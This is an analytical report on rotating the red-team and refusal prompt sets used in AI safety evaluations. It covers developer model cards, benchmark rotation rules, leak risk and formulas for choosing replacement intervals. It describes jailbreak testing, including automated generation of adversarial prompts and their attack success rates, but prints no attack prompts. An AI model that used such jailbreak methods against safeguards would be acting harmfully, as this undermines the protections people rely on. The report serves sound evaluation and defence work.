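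Google DeepMind replaces or adds prompts. In both its November 2025 and August 2026 cards, it says that it updates its "query sets to ensure balance and maintain a high standard of results". Because the sentence is the same in both, readers can't tell how much the prompts changed between them. The wording may be left over from an earlier card, since a footnote in the 2026 card names Gemini 3 Flash as the model for comparison, while the table above it uses Gemini 3.6 Flash.

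In October, Google DeepMind published a longer safety report for its newest main model. In its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on static evaluations (fixed tests), independent outside testing and evaluation awareness.

### xAI's reuse of a refusal test

xAI used the same refusal test on at least four models over more than seven months. The test appears in the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated August 20, 2025, and xAI reused it in the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September and the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November. xAI was still using it on April 7, 2026, in the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which describes several thousand prompts in six languages.

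By July, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) no longer linked its refusal test to Grok 4. It describes harmful requests whose intent ranges from clear to well hidden, in the same six languages as the old set. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describes its test similarly. Because the languages match, xAI may have revised the old set instead of starting again, but it doesn't explain the change.

| Model | Date of card | Stated origin of the refusal test | Share of harmful requests answered |
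|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | Reused from Grok 4 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | Reused from Grok 4 | 0.00 |
| Grok 4.5 | July 2026 | Not given | 1.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | Not given | 0.93% |

The old test was saturated by September 2025. Because of rounding, a published score of 0.00 could mean any failure rate below 0.5%. On 3,000 prompts, a model with no failures and one with 14 would both score 0.00.

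Other tests still found differences between the models. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI reports an automated audit that builds detailed scenarios from handwritten starting points. In ordinary chat, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse in 19% of scenarios, Grok 4.1 in 33% and Grok 4.20 in 14%. Models with near-perfect scores on the old test can therefore still behave very differently. These rates aren't evidence that anyone had tuned Grok to the old prompts, because the audit puts much more pressure on models than direct requests do.

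xAI didn't publish a score for Grok 4.20 on the new test, so readers can't tell whether the rise to 1.1% for Grok 4.5 came from the prompts, the grader or the model. The later fall to 0.93% could easily be chance. On 3,000 prompts, it would mean 28 failures instead of 33.

xAI's jailbreak tests are harder to interpret. In July, xAI described a "continuously updated" set of attacks, to which Grok 4.5 gave in 0.73% of the time. In August, xAI used the same description and again gave 0.73% for Grok 4.5, compared with 0.04% for Grok 4.6. All the other refusal results for Grok 4.5 that appear in both cards match too. The likeliest explanation is that xAI copied the July figures instead of running Grok 4.5 again. If it had updated the attacks in the meantime, it was comparing the two models on different prompts.

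Grok 4.6's improvement on these attacks is too large to be chance. A rate of 0.04% implies at least about 2,200 attempts, and on 2,500 attempts the number of failures would have fallen from 18 to one. But on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test, the failure rate rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. We would expect this pattern if xAI had fixed the failures in its own set without making the model more robust in general. Another possible explanation is that the two tests use different kinds of attack. If StrongREJECT had about 300 prompts, failures would have risen from about five to 12, which could be chance.

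Continuously updating a prompt set can also hide new weaknesses if the old attacks stay in it. Suppose 40 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the developer fixes all 40 failures. It then adds 100 new attacks, of which 10 succeed on the next model. The overall success rate falls from 4% to 0.9%, even though 10% of the new attacks succeed. xAI treats remaining failures as cases for "monitoring and patching", but doesn't say whether it removes the attacks afterwards. Reporting old and new attacks separately would make new weaknesses easier to see.

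xAI kept its child-safety test between July and August, as it states in the Grok 4.6 card, and both models scored 0.00% on it. An unchanged set makes sense there, since any failure would be serious. For its hacking-related requests, xAI gives a version number, HackerBench v0.2, so readers can at least see that both models faced the same named version.

### What remains unpublished

In the sections on their main refusal and jailbreak tests, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI don't state when they wrote the prompts, how many times they have run them or what share they have replaced since the previous card. xAI's earlier cards come closest, because readers can count the models on which xAI reused the Grok 4 test. Readers can also trace OpenAI's image safety test, which first appeared with ChatGPT agent, before GPT-5's release in August 2025, and was still in the Astra card more than a year later.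 Neither history shows whether the prompts stayed the same, because a developer can change a test's prompts without renaming the test.

OpenAI discloses more about some tests of whether Astra obeys restrictions. It says it built two of them after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have trained on them, though later models could. On September 22, less than three weeks after publishing the card, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of these tests, and it added Astra's results on the new versions. Readers therefore have one model's results on both versions. OpenAI could publish similar notes for the main refusal sets without revealing any prompts.

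The number of uses matters because developers now release models often. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists ten general-purpose Gemini models with cards dated between November 18, 2025 and October 13, 2026, not counting specialised image and audio models. If the company had run the same prompt set once on each model, it would have used the set ten times in under a year, and more if it also tested unfinished versions.

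## How benchmark organisations rotate their prompts

Benchmark organisations publish more of their rules for replacing prompts than AI developers do. Some replace prompts on a fixed date, while others do so when measurements show that the prompts have lost their value, after a developer has seen them once, or when a whole set no longer seems useful. Several of the best-documented examples come from tests of abilities such as mathematics and reasoning, but their rules could also apply to red-team prompts.

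### Practice, official and reserve sets

MLCommons lets developers practise on half of AILuminate's 24,000 English prompts and grades their models on the other half. Its *Technical Users* guide describes four versions of the test.

| Test | Prompts | Grader | What the developer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200, public | Open-source | Verdict on each prompt |
| Offline practice | 12,000, under licence | Open-source | Verdict on each prompt |
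| Online practice | 12,000, under licence | MLCommons' private grader | Verdict on each prompt |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private grader | Grades only |

Developers can publish only the official test result under MLCommons' name. They have to arrange that test with MLCommons, which won't show them which prompts their model failed.

The guide describes the online practice test as a random subset of about half the full benchmark set. That is probably the practice half, since it has 12,000 prompts and shares none with the official set. The guide also describes the demo prompts as a sample of the official test, but this looks like a mistake because Ghosh and colleagues describe the public prompts as a tenth of the practice set.

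The online practice test protects the hidden prompts, but it gives developers the private grader's verdicts on up to 12,000 responses. A developer could use those verdicts to train a copy of the grader, then filter out responses that the copy rejects. Ghosh and colleagues list this risk in their appendix, but the only safeguard they mark as adopted is keeping the grader unpublished.

Comparing a model's practice and official results can reveal overfitting to the practice prompts. MLCommons balanced the two halves so that a model should score about the same on both, and asks developers to contact it if the two grades differ significantly. For a model that fails 2% of prompts, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.35 percentage points overall, or 1.2 points in a single hazard category.

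However, the comparison may miss some overfitting. MLCommons allowed suppliers to write several variants of one original prompt, and drew both halves at random from the same pool. If variants of one prompt ended up in both halves, a model trained on the practice half would also do better on the official half. MLCommons required suppliers to explain how they had made the variants, so it has the information to keep all variants of a prompt in the same half.

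MLCommons also has reserve prompts, which it can add to the official set and monitor for signs of overfitting. In the appendix, Ghosh and colleagues mark this measure and periodic retesting of every model as adopted, and searching the internet for leaked prompts as not adopted. The entries are dated January 30, 2015, presumably a misprint for 2025. AILuminate was so new then that "adopted" may have meant only that MLCommons intended to do these things.

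When MLCommons replaces a version of the benchmark, scores from the old version expire. A company that advertises an expired score has to give the version number and state that the result is "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". It can still run the old version for internal development, or for a scientific paper that also reports results from the newest version. This rule stops companies from advertising a good score on an easy old set, but it doesn't show whether models have improved.

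### Retiring prompts by measurement instead of by date

In April 2026, MLCommons announced its Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, under which measurements of how well prompts work will decide when to replace them. It explicitly rejects waiting for "calendar cycles". It lists three signs of wear:

- The prompt no longer separates safer models from less safe ones.
- Nearly every model passes it.
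- Its results have become correlated with those of other prompts, so it adds little new information.

MLCommons plans to measure these with item response theory. Each time it adds or retires prompts, it will also recalculate the balance across the 12 hazard categories, the range of difficulty and the variety of language. If fraud prompts become scarce, for example, MLCommons will request more in its next order to prompt writers. This should prevent the set from gradually filling up with the hazards that are easiest to write about.

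Some hard prompts are also hard to grade. MLCommons plans to send these to qualified human reviewers instead of dropping them or accepting unreliable verdicts. It cites Messing (2026), which attributes 44–61% of the variance in safety measurements to graders disagreeing about particular items. A prompt can therefore appear to have stopped separating models when the problem is unreliable grading. MLCommons also wants to report the share of prompts in each hazard category that human reviewers have checked.

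Most of this is still a plan. The official test, the hidden set and the reserve prompts already exist, and the double-blind pilot in August used some of the reserve prompts. But MLCommons is building the first working parts of the stewardship system during 2026, and it describes measurement-driven rotation as something it will do. It has promised a paper with the exact criteria for choosing and retiring prompts.

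Those criteria matter because a simple rule could discard thousands of useful prompts. Suppose MLCommons tests 20 models, each with a 98% chance of passing any given prompt. If their failures are independent, about two-thirds of the prompts will produce no failures by chance. A rule that retired all of these would remove about 8,000 of the 12,000 prompts, although they were no easier than the rest.

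The same rule would also make new models look safer than the old ones even when they aren't, as happens with any set built from earlier models' failures. The 20 models would average only 94% on the 4,000 remaining prompts, while a new model that was no safer would score 98%. To avoid this, MLCommons would need to rerun the old models on the remaining prompts instead of reusing their old results.

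Measurements can also miss a leak. Suppose the developer of the safest models obtains 50 prompts and trains its next model to pass them, while other developers' models still fail. Those prompts now appear to separate safer models from less safe ones better than before, so measuring that separation gives no reason to retire them. The correlation measure might help detect the leak, because one developer's models would suddenly start passing the 50 prompts together. MLCommons also plans to measure "overfitting resistance", but hasn't yet explained how.

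### Replacement on a schedule

LiveBench is a public test of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other abilities. Its creators replace all of the questions every six months, according to *LiveBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's guide to running the test. They delay publishing the newest questions, so a question may have little time left in the test by the time a developer can download it and train on it.

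Epoch AI's *LiveBench* describes each release as having a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring method, so models tested on the same release are comparable. Comparing models across releases is harder. If a sixth of the questions were replaced each month, successive releases would share five-sixths of their questions, which could serve as anchors. Releases six months apart would share none, so comparing them would depend on linking each release to the next.

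Replacing questions on a schedule limits how long a leaked question can distort scores, even if nobody notices the leak. But it also discards questions that still work and requires a steady supply of new ones. LiveBench can draw questions from recently published information and datasets, and software can check the answers, whereas people have to write and review red-team prompts. To replace AILuminate's official set every six months, MLCommons would need 24,000 new prompts a year in English alone, as many as it commissioned for the practice and official sets combined.

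Scheduled replacement doesn't prevent saturation. If the new prompts are as easy as the old ones, models will pass nearly all of them on the first day.

### Counting only a developer's first contact

Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards rank models on private prompts. When Scale AI announced them, a model was eligible by default only if its developer had never had a model tested on those prompts before.

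Under this rule, Scale AI can still use a prompt that one developer's models have answered to rank a model from a developer whose models haven't. One set of prompts can therefore cover many developers that each enter once, but ranking several models from one company at separate launches takes a new set each time. Google DeepMind released ten general-purpose Gemini models in under a year, so ranking all ten this way would take ten sets.

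Under such a rule, an evaluator can still compare a new model with its predecessor by testing both on the same day. Neither model's training could then have benefited from the other's test. But the evaluator can't add a third model to the comparison later.

Scale AI also allowed exceptions for major launches when it believed the risk of overfitting was low. This keeps important models on the leaderboard, but their developers may have had access to the prompts when others hadn't. Large companies are more likely to have launches that count as major. Marking the exceptions on the leaderboard would let readers take this into account.

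In a 2025 version of its leaderboard page, Scale AI stated the rule without mentioning exceptions. The rule was meant to keep out models whose developers had seen the prompts before, but it can't ensure that a test separates the best models. On the same page, the top five models in mathematics scored between 94.85% and 96.60%, with overlapping margins of error, so the test could barely separate them.

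### Replacing a whole set after long reuse

ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles first published in 2019, has a private set that its organisers reused in competitions. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that four years of competitions allowed about 10,000 evaluations, and that the organisers suspect the set is now overfit. Competition rules kept the private puzzles hidden from entrants, so if the organisers are right, the overfitting came mainly from entrants learning from their scores.

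The private set also seems to have contained many fairly easy puzzles. By 2020, entries had between them solved 49% of the puzzles, while the three best final scores in 2024 averaged 44.5%. A combination of methods from 2020 might therefore have matched the best entries four years later.

In December 2024, the organisers announced OpenAI's result on a new set of the same kind of puzzles. The model scored 88%, but it used far more computing power than the competition allowed. McGregor and colleagues adjusted for this and put the score at 53%. The puzzles, the entrant and the computing budget had all changed, so the result can't show how much the old scores were inflated. Running the old competition entries on the new puzzles would give a better estimate.

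The organisers call the new set "semi-private" because they let models answer it on servers they don't control, though they try to ensure that developers don't log the puzzles. They can therefore test proprietary models, but this exposes the set in a way that the private competition didn't. In 2025 they introduced ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to the original test.

Keeping the same prompts for years makes entrants' scores from that period easy to compare. But an evaluator who suspects overfitting after 10,000 evaluations can't easily tell when it began, or whether even the first 1,000 scores were sound. Testing a few new prompts alongside the old ones each year would give a much better idea.

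### Regenerating prompts from a recipe

Evaluators could also keep the method for writing prompts and generate a new set whenever they need one. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) tested this with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset. They used existing automated methods to produce many adversarial versions of the requests, tried these on four small open models, and selected 500 that worked well. They then ran the selected prompts on models they had not used in the selection.

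The prompts worked on most of these new models. Their average attack success rate across ten of the models was 81.8%, compared with 53.1% for a random selection from the same pool and 18.4% for HarmBench's own prompts. In a wider test, the rate for ten of 13 held-out models was higher than the average for the four models used in selection. Zhang and colleagues say the rate was above 60% for every held-out model, but elsewhere they give 7.0% for a version of Llama 3 that they also list as an evaluation model.

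Choosing the most successful prompts made the test worse at telling models apart. The 500 most successful prompts clearly separated 32 of the 45 possible pairs among the ten models, while the random selection separated 39. When nearly every prompt succeeds against nearly every model, the models' scores are all close to the maximum and hard to distinguish. Choosing the most successful prompts for each harmful request separated 38 pairs, with an average success rate of 73.3%. An evaluator who wants to compare models should therefore not simply pick the most successful prompts available.

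Zhang and colleagues also generated a second set that contained none of the original 500 prompts. The rankings of the ten models on the two sets had a correlation of 0.822, which means only four of the 45 pairs of models swapped order. The method can evidently replace every prompt while keeping the ranking much the same.

But this doesn't show that regeneration solves contamination. Both sets came from the same 200 requests and methods, and the experiment didn't include a model trained on the first set. Such a model might do well on the second set and still fail on prompts from another source. A developer can also run a published recipe and train on the output before the evaluator generates the next test.

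Zhang and colleagues claim that renewing the test takes minimal human effort because an evaluator only has to rerun the process, but in the main text they don't measure how much labour or computing this takes. Someone would still need to check that the new prompts are realistic, that they cover the intended hazards and that the grader handles them well. The method also doesn't produce harmless partner prompts, and Zhang and colleagues leave over-refusal to future work.

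### Ratings of how long benchmarks last

McGregor and colleagues rated 26 benchmarks in a project called BenchRisk. One of its five scores, longevity, measures how well a benchmark guards against losing its value over time. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity, and ARC-AGI's private set scored 52. No other benchmark scored above 28, and six scored zero. MLCommons reports a median of 5, but the median of the published scores is 5.5.

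The ratings come from a list of 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 measures that reduce the risk. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, and the raters assume it will happen unless the benchmark's creators have acted to prevent it. For example, the risk that developers can run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Refusing to run the test on demand, as MLCommons does with AILuminate's official set, cuts the likelihood from 1 to 0.3. This lowers the risk from 0.8 to 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. Raters add up the points and convert the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

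These severities and reductions are expert judgements, not measurements. For most benchmarks, one rater went through the public documents and a second reviewed the ratings until the two agreed. Five team members separately rated BBQ, a test of social bias, and all five agreed on 117 of the 196 measures. Their overall agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.53, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

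MLCommons describes BenchRisk as independent, but six of its 11 authors also co-wrote the AILuminate paper. BenchRisk began as a list of problems and fixes that people working on AILuminate and its predecessor had collected. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour the benchmarks they examined first. It could also count against those benchmarks, because the team had more time to find their faults.

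The raters also knew more about some benchmarks than others. For three benchmarks, the benchmark's own authors entered the scores, and McGregor and colleagues confirmed them. AILuminate was apparently one of these, since BenchRisk marks exactly three benchmarks as sharing an author with it. McGregor and colleagues warn that ratings based only on public documents tend to be too low, because raters can't credit a measure they don't know about. AILuminate's lead may therefore be partly due to better information. But this alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 70 points from the median, because most of the other benchmarks had published their questions.

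A high BenchRisk longevity rating also doesn't show that a benchmark will last. McGregor and colleagues compared how quickly scores rose on seven benchmarks that had human results for comparison. Scores rose most slowly on ARC-AGI's private set, but the other six benchmarks all had low longevity ratings, and the researchers considered the sample far too small to draw conclusions. ARC-AGI may also have lasted because its puzzles were hard for language models. Its organisers now suspect overfitting, even though it has the second-highest rating. BenchRisk is more useful as a checklist of precautions than for forecasting how many months a prompt set has left.

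### What official guidance asks

Governments have published advice on saturation and contamination, but much of it concerns tests of ability. *Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives guidance to outside evaluators on behalf of nine countries and the European Union. It explicitly excludes red-team testing, including automated refusal tests, and covers only how to use existing tests, not how to build new ones. Evaluators who have to commission and retire prompts therefore need other guidance.

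Some of its advice still applies to private red-team sets. Evaluators of leading models should pay special attention to whether a test is saturated. They should consider contamination, which they can reduce by keeping questions or answers private, and check that the difficulty suits the intended comparison. They should always compare models using the same scoring criteria and graders.

The Network bases its design principles on NIST AI 800-2, guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The principles are comparability, external validity and cost control. External validity means that test results carry over to real-world conditions. A leaked or outdated prompt set makes this less likely. Replacing prompts can therefore improve external validity, but it makes results harder to compare, and the cost of writing and checking new prompts limits how often an evaluator can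 do it.

According to the Network, the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Evaluators can replace prompts without losing reproducibility if they keep the old version and record which version each model was tested on. Destroying the old prompts would make the test much harder to repeat.

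### What happens to retired prompts

LiveBench eventually publishes its questions so that outsiders can check them for mistakes and reproduce old scores. Publishing red-team prompts also gives attackers material to use and developers more prompts to train on. That training could make models safer, but it could also inflate scores on close variants still in the active or reserve set. Before publishing, an evaluator should search for such variants and either retire them too or keep the prompts and all their variants private.

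MLCommons owns AILuminate's prompts and has reserved the right to release them under a public licence. It didn't specify in its announcement of the stewardship system what will happen to prompts after it retires them. Its rules allow companies and researchers to keep using old versions, and it can't destroy the retired prompts immediately if it wants that use to continue.

MLCommons could also move retired prompts from the official set to the practice set. Developers would get more realistic practice, and MLCommons would have fewer new practice prompts to commission. But if it retires prompts because models pass them, the practice set would become easier than the official one, and a gap between the two scores would no longer be a clear sign of overfitting. Keeping the retired prompts in a separate, labelled part of the practice set would avoid this problem.

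Destroying old prompts gives the strongest protection against later leaks from the evaluator's own files, but it can't remove copies from a developer's logs. It also prevents the evaluator from running a new reference model on the old set or checking whether an old failure has returned. A sealed archive keeps those options open. The evaluator could store the prompts with the responses, the grader's verdicts and the dates of use, and let independent reviewers read them in confidence.

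## Working out a replacement interval

*EsoLang-Bench* (2026), a test of coding in obscure programming languages, schedules a new private set of at least 40 problems every six months. That interval could be far too long for some sets of red-team prompts and needlessly short for others. An evaluator can choose a better interval by estimating how quickly a set loses its usefulness and how much error each replacement adds. The inputs below are only examples, and evaluators would have to measure their own.

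### Balancing bias against link error

Suppose exposure makes a prompt set overstate how safe models are, and this bias grows by β percentage points a month. If the evaluator replaces the set every T months, the bias climbs from zero to βT before each replacement. The squared bias averages β²T²/3 over the interval. Squaring gives large errors more weight and lets the evaluator add bias and chance error.

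Each replacement also needs a link between the old and new sets, which has a standard error of σ points. Suppose readers follow a trend for H months and compare every score with the first one. By the end, H/T links separate the newest score from the first, and over the whole period the average is half that number. If the link errors are independent, their variances add, which gives σ²H/(2T) on average. The average squared error is therefore

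β²T²/3 + σ²H/(2T).

Waiting longer increases the bias, and replacing sooner adds more links. The total is smallest at

T = (3σ²H/(4β²))^(1/3).

The table shows the results for a link error of 1 point and a three-year trend. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

| Growth in bias per month (β) | Best interval (T) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 14 months | 1.4 points |
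| 0.5 points | 4.8 months | 2.4 points |
| 1 point | 3 months | 3.0 points |

The best interval changes fairly slowly with σ. When β is 0.5, doubling the link error to 2 points lengthens the interval from 4.8 months to 7.6, which is less than double, because each extra month adds more squared bias than the month before. The length of the trend matters even less, and a six-year trend would give 6 months. Replacing the set at half the best interval raises the typical error by only 19%, and replacing it at twice the best interval raises it by only 29%.

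The growth in bias, β, is the hardest input to measure. An evaluator can estimate it by comparing old prompts with new twins and dividing the inflation by the set's age. If a ten-month-old set overstates safety by 5 points, β is 0.5 points per month. But with 500 prompts in each set, the 5-point estimate has a standard error of about 2 points, so β could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and the best interval anywhere from 3 to 14 months. One comparison is enough to rule out replacing the set every week or every three years, but not to choose between quarterly and yearly replacement.

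The formula also assumes that link errors accumulate. If the same reference model answers every version of the set, most of these errors cancel, and tracking a long trend is no longer a reason to delay replacement. The interval then depends on the budget for new prompts. Bias also stops growing once the measured failure rate reaches zero. For a model that truly fails on 2% of prompts, that would happen after four months if bias grew by 0.5 points a month.

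### Release decisions need unused prompts

Someone deciding whether to release a model needs to know how safe it is now. This decision doesn't require tracking a trend, so H is zero, the link term vanishes, and the formula gives an interval of zero. The evaluator should therefore use prompts that this developer's models have never received.

A release standard can bring the linking problem back. If a company decided last year that models must fail on no more than 2% of prompts, it based that limit on last year's prompts, and the new ones may be harder. The evaluator can avoid this by running the current model and the new one on the same unused prompts on the same day and checking whether the new model is at least as safe.

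Unused prompts remove the bias but not the chance error. With 1,000 prompts and a failure rate of 2%, the 95% margin of error is still about 0.9 percentage points either way.

### Sudden leaks

The formula describes gradual wear, but a leak can expose a whole set in a day. If each evaluation has a probability q of leaking the set, and leaks are independent, the set is still private after u evaluations with probability

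(1 − q)^u.

If each evaluation has a 2% chance of leaking the prompts, the probability that a set is still private is 78% after 12 uses and 49% after 35. This rate is hard to measure because leaks are rare and often go unnoticed. An evaluator who has run 30 evaluations without a leak can't rule out a rate of almost 10% per evaluation, which would give a set a 30% chance of staying private through 12 uses.

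Some uses of a prompt carry more risk than others. Zara (2006), in *Defining Item Compromise*, points out that showing a professional exam question once to the wrong candidate can compromise it, while hundreds of thousands of other candidates might see a question without any harm. Red-team evaluators face similar differences in risk. *M-GATE* (2026), a private test of grammar and translation, uses no-training or zero-retention terms where providers offer them, but sends its test items to other providers under standard terms.

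An evaluator can assign each kind of use its own risk of a leak, then multiply the chances of staying private. Suppose nine evaluations under zero-retention terms carry a 0.5% risk each, and three under standard terms carry 5% each. The set has an 82% chance of staying private through all 12, and most of the risk comes from the three under standard terms. Running the prompts on an open-weight model on the evaluator's own machine adds almost no risk.

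Repeated evaluations of one developer's models aren't independent, though. If the developer's servers store prompts, they probably store them every time, so much of the risk comes with the first evaluation. This supports Scale AI's rule of ranking only models from developers that are new to its prompts. The company also said in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024) that it would grey out any exceptions on the leaderboard and note their overfitting risk.

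### Counting uses as well as months

Laboratories face a similar choice when they decide how often to recalibrate their instruments. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), published by the international measurement bodies ILAC and OIML and replaced by a 2022 edition, describes setting the interval in hours of use instead of months. This suits instruments that wear mechanically, because the cost of calibration then depends on how much the laboratory uses them, but it doesn't suit those that drift while sitting on a shelf.

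Red-team prompts lose value through both use and age. Each evaluation gives the developer another chance to store the prompts or tune against the score. Even an unused prompt can lose value as new forms of misuse appear, models improve, or its author writes something similar for a developer. An evaluator should therefore limit both the number of uses and the age of a prompt, and retire it when it reaches either limit.

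The guidelines advise against keeping the first interval without review. In their "staircase" method, a laboratory lengthens the interval if the instrument's error is within, for example, 80% of the permitted maximum, and shortens it if the error exceeds the maximum. An evaluator who tolerates 3 points of bias could lengthen the interval if the measured bias is below 2.4 points and shorten it if the bias is above 3. A single comparison of 500 prompts is too noisy to justify a change, so the evaluator should average several first.

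### How many prompts to commission

The number of new prompts needed each year is

active prompts × evaluations per year / permitted uses.

With 2,000 active prompts, 12 evaluations a year and six permitted uses per prompt, the evaluator needs 2,000 × 12 / 6 = 4,000 new prompts a year. Each prompt lasts six months. At a 2% leak risk per use, the set has an 89% chance of staying private for all six uses. Permitting only three uses would double the number of new prompts to 8,000 a year, and permitting 12 would halve it to 2,000.

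The evaluator may have to commission many more drafts than that. If every harmful prompt has a harmless partner, the number doubles, and some drafts will also fail review. The National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) reports that about half of the new questions for the US school assessment fail in trials, so its organisers have to develop twice as many as they need. If the same proportion of red-team prompts failed, 4,000 usable pairs would require 16,000 drafts.

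Costs in other fields vary widely. The National Academies report puts the average cost of creating and reviewing a NAEP question at about $3,700, and says this is well above what other testing programmes pay. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) reports that experts earned about $100 an hour to write and check questions for GPQA, a difficult science test. At that rate, a red-team prompt that took an expert half an hour would cost about $50.

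Language models can write test items much more cheaply. *DRBench Pro* (2026) lists $1,610.61 in model charges for constructing 144 research tasks, or about $11 each. Most of that went toward assembling background knowledge, and writing each question cost only about 12 cents. People still have to check such items. For *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of Korean law, each legal expert received about $75 to revise 20 items and evaluate 60, or less than a dollar per item.

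| Basis for the estimate | Cost per item | Cost of 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges in *DRBench Pro* | $11 | $45,000 |
| Half an hour of expert time at $100 an hour | $50 | $200,000 |
| Creation and review of NAEP questions | $3,700 | $14.8 million |

Red-team prompts probably belong near the lower end, since they are short and don't need trials in schools. But prompts written by a model may resemble the ones a developer uses in training, and prompts about biological weapons or hacking need reviewers with rare expertise.

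A limited budget need not increase the error much. Suppose the formula gives an interval of 4.8 months, but the evaluator can afford only two sets of 2,000 prompts a year. Replacing the set every six months instead raises the typical error by about 3%.

### Replacing the whole set or part of it

The evaluator could replace all 2,000 prompts every six months or a sixth of them every month. Both methods use 4,000 new prompts a year and keep each prompt for six months, but they distribute the errors differently.

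If β is 0.5 and the evaluator replaces the whole set at once, the bias rises from zero to 3 points and then drops back. A model tested just before the replacement looks safer than an identical one tested just after it. If the evaluator instead replaces some of the prompts each month, the set always contains prompts of all ages and the bias stays near 1.5 points. Because this error is roughly constant, it mostly cancels when the evaluator compares two models.

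Partial replacement also makes comparisons between neighbouring months more precise. Suppose chance differences in difficulty between two full sets shift scores by about 1 point. Replacing a sixth of the prompts each month shifts scores by only about 0.4 points from one month to the next. After six months, every prompt is new and the shift is back to about 1 point. Partial replacement therefore helps compare successive models much more than it helps measure trends over several years.

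Replacing the whole set every six months makes leaks easier to detect than replacing part of it each month, because the evaluator can compare 2,000 new prompts with 2,000 old ones, while a monthly batch has only about 333. Full replacement also gives the evaluator an unbiased score each time, which a set of mixed ages never provides.

### Exposure limits in computerised exams

*Controlling Item Exposure Rates in a Realistic Adaptive Testing Paradigm CAT* (1993) explains that organisers of paper exams control question exposure by limiting how often they reuse a test and how often a candidate can retake it. Computerised adaptive exams, which choose each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, need other methods because candidates can take them almost continuously and the questions are expensive to produce.

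The Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many US graduate schools require, showed what can happen when a test has too few questions. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) introduced an adaptive version in November 1993. According to the court opinion in a later lawsuit, *Educ. Testing Serv. v. Stanley H. Kaplan, Educ. Ctr., Ltd* (Motz, 1997), ETS used the same pool of questions continuously until it brought in a second in October 1994.

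Kaplan, a test-preparation company, sent 22 employees to take the test in the second half of 1994. The four who took it in August saw the old pool, so their recollections were no use after October. The other 18 took it between late October and early December, and Kaplan compiled a list of about 200 questions then in use. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Electronic Grad School Test Challenged* (1994), Kaplan told ETS that its employees had collected 70–80% of the questions. If so, the pool held fewer than 300 questions.

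ETS suspended the computerised test for the last week of December, offered it less often in 1995, began rotating several pools of questions and wrote new ones faster. It also sued Kaplan for copying its questions. Kaplan agreed to pay $150,000 and not to copy them again (Viadero, 1998, *ETS Settles Lawsuit Against Kaplan Over Alleged Misuse of Test Questions*).

A year before the launch, ETS staff warned internally that candidates might memorise questions and share them, according to *ETS and Test Cheating* by FairTest, a group critical of standardised testing. *The Test No One Needs*, a 1995 opinion article in Education Week, says that ETS economised on the number of questions because the adaptive test cost about twice as much to give as the paper one. Rotation didn't end the leaks. The Harvard Crimson reported that GRE questions appeared on websites in Asia in about 2002, and put the number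 of test dates at more than 250 a year.

A new question pool made what Kaplan knew in August useless, but Kaplan needed only about six weeks to collect much of the next pool. Replacing questions limits how long stolen ones stay useful, but it doesn't prevent the theft. A red-team evaluator is in a weaker position than ETS was, because a single evaluation can expose the entire set of prompts.

Wise and Kingsbury (2000), in *Practical Issues in Developing and Maintaining a Computerized Adaptive Testing Program*, doubt whether splitting an exam's questions into several pools improves security, because each smaller pool is easier to memorise. Red-team evaluators don't have this problem when they keep prompts in separate batches, because a server can store 12,000 prompts as easily as 1,000. If one batch leaks, the others are still private.

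Exam designers also cap how often each question appears. In the widely used Sympson–Hetter method, the software randomly decides whether to show each question it selects, so that no question reaches more than a chosen share of candidates. An evaluator could similarly draw 500 prompts at random from 2,000 for each evaluation. Each prompt would be used a quarter as often, and the yearly order of new prompts would fall from 4,000 to 1,000. But the standard error for a model that responds safely 95% of the time would double to about 1 point, and two models would share only about a quarter of their prompts.

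A cap on average exposure can still allow heavy exposure within a subgroup. *A Review of Item Exposure Control Procedures for Enhancing Test Security* describes a simulation in which a very difficult question reached 20% of candidates overall but nearly all of the most able. Similarly, 12 evaluations across six developers average two each, but one developer may account for seven. Evaluators should therefore count uses separately for each developer.

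Some exam programmes keep such a record for each candidate and "turn off" any question that person has already seen. Zara mentions a national exam whose organisers found evidence that candidates used their first attempt to study the questions and tried hard only on the next. A developer could do the same by submitting an early version of a model that it never intends to release, so tests of such versions should count as uses too.

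### A complete policy for an invented evaluator

Suppose an outside evaluator tests one developer's models every month and advises on four releases a year. It has measured a bias of about 0.5 points a month and a link error of about 1 point. It estimates the leak risk at 2% per evaluation. It could divide its prompts as follows:

| Set | Size | When the evaluator uses it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
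| Release reserve | 1,000 per release | Once, for the release decision | Moves to the rotating set |
| Rotating set | 2,000 | Every month | Oldest half every three months |
| Anchor set | 300 | Twice a year | A third each year |
| Regression set | 500 at first | Every month | None |

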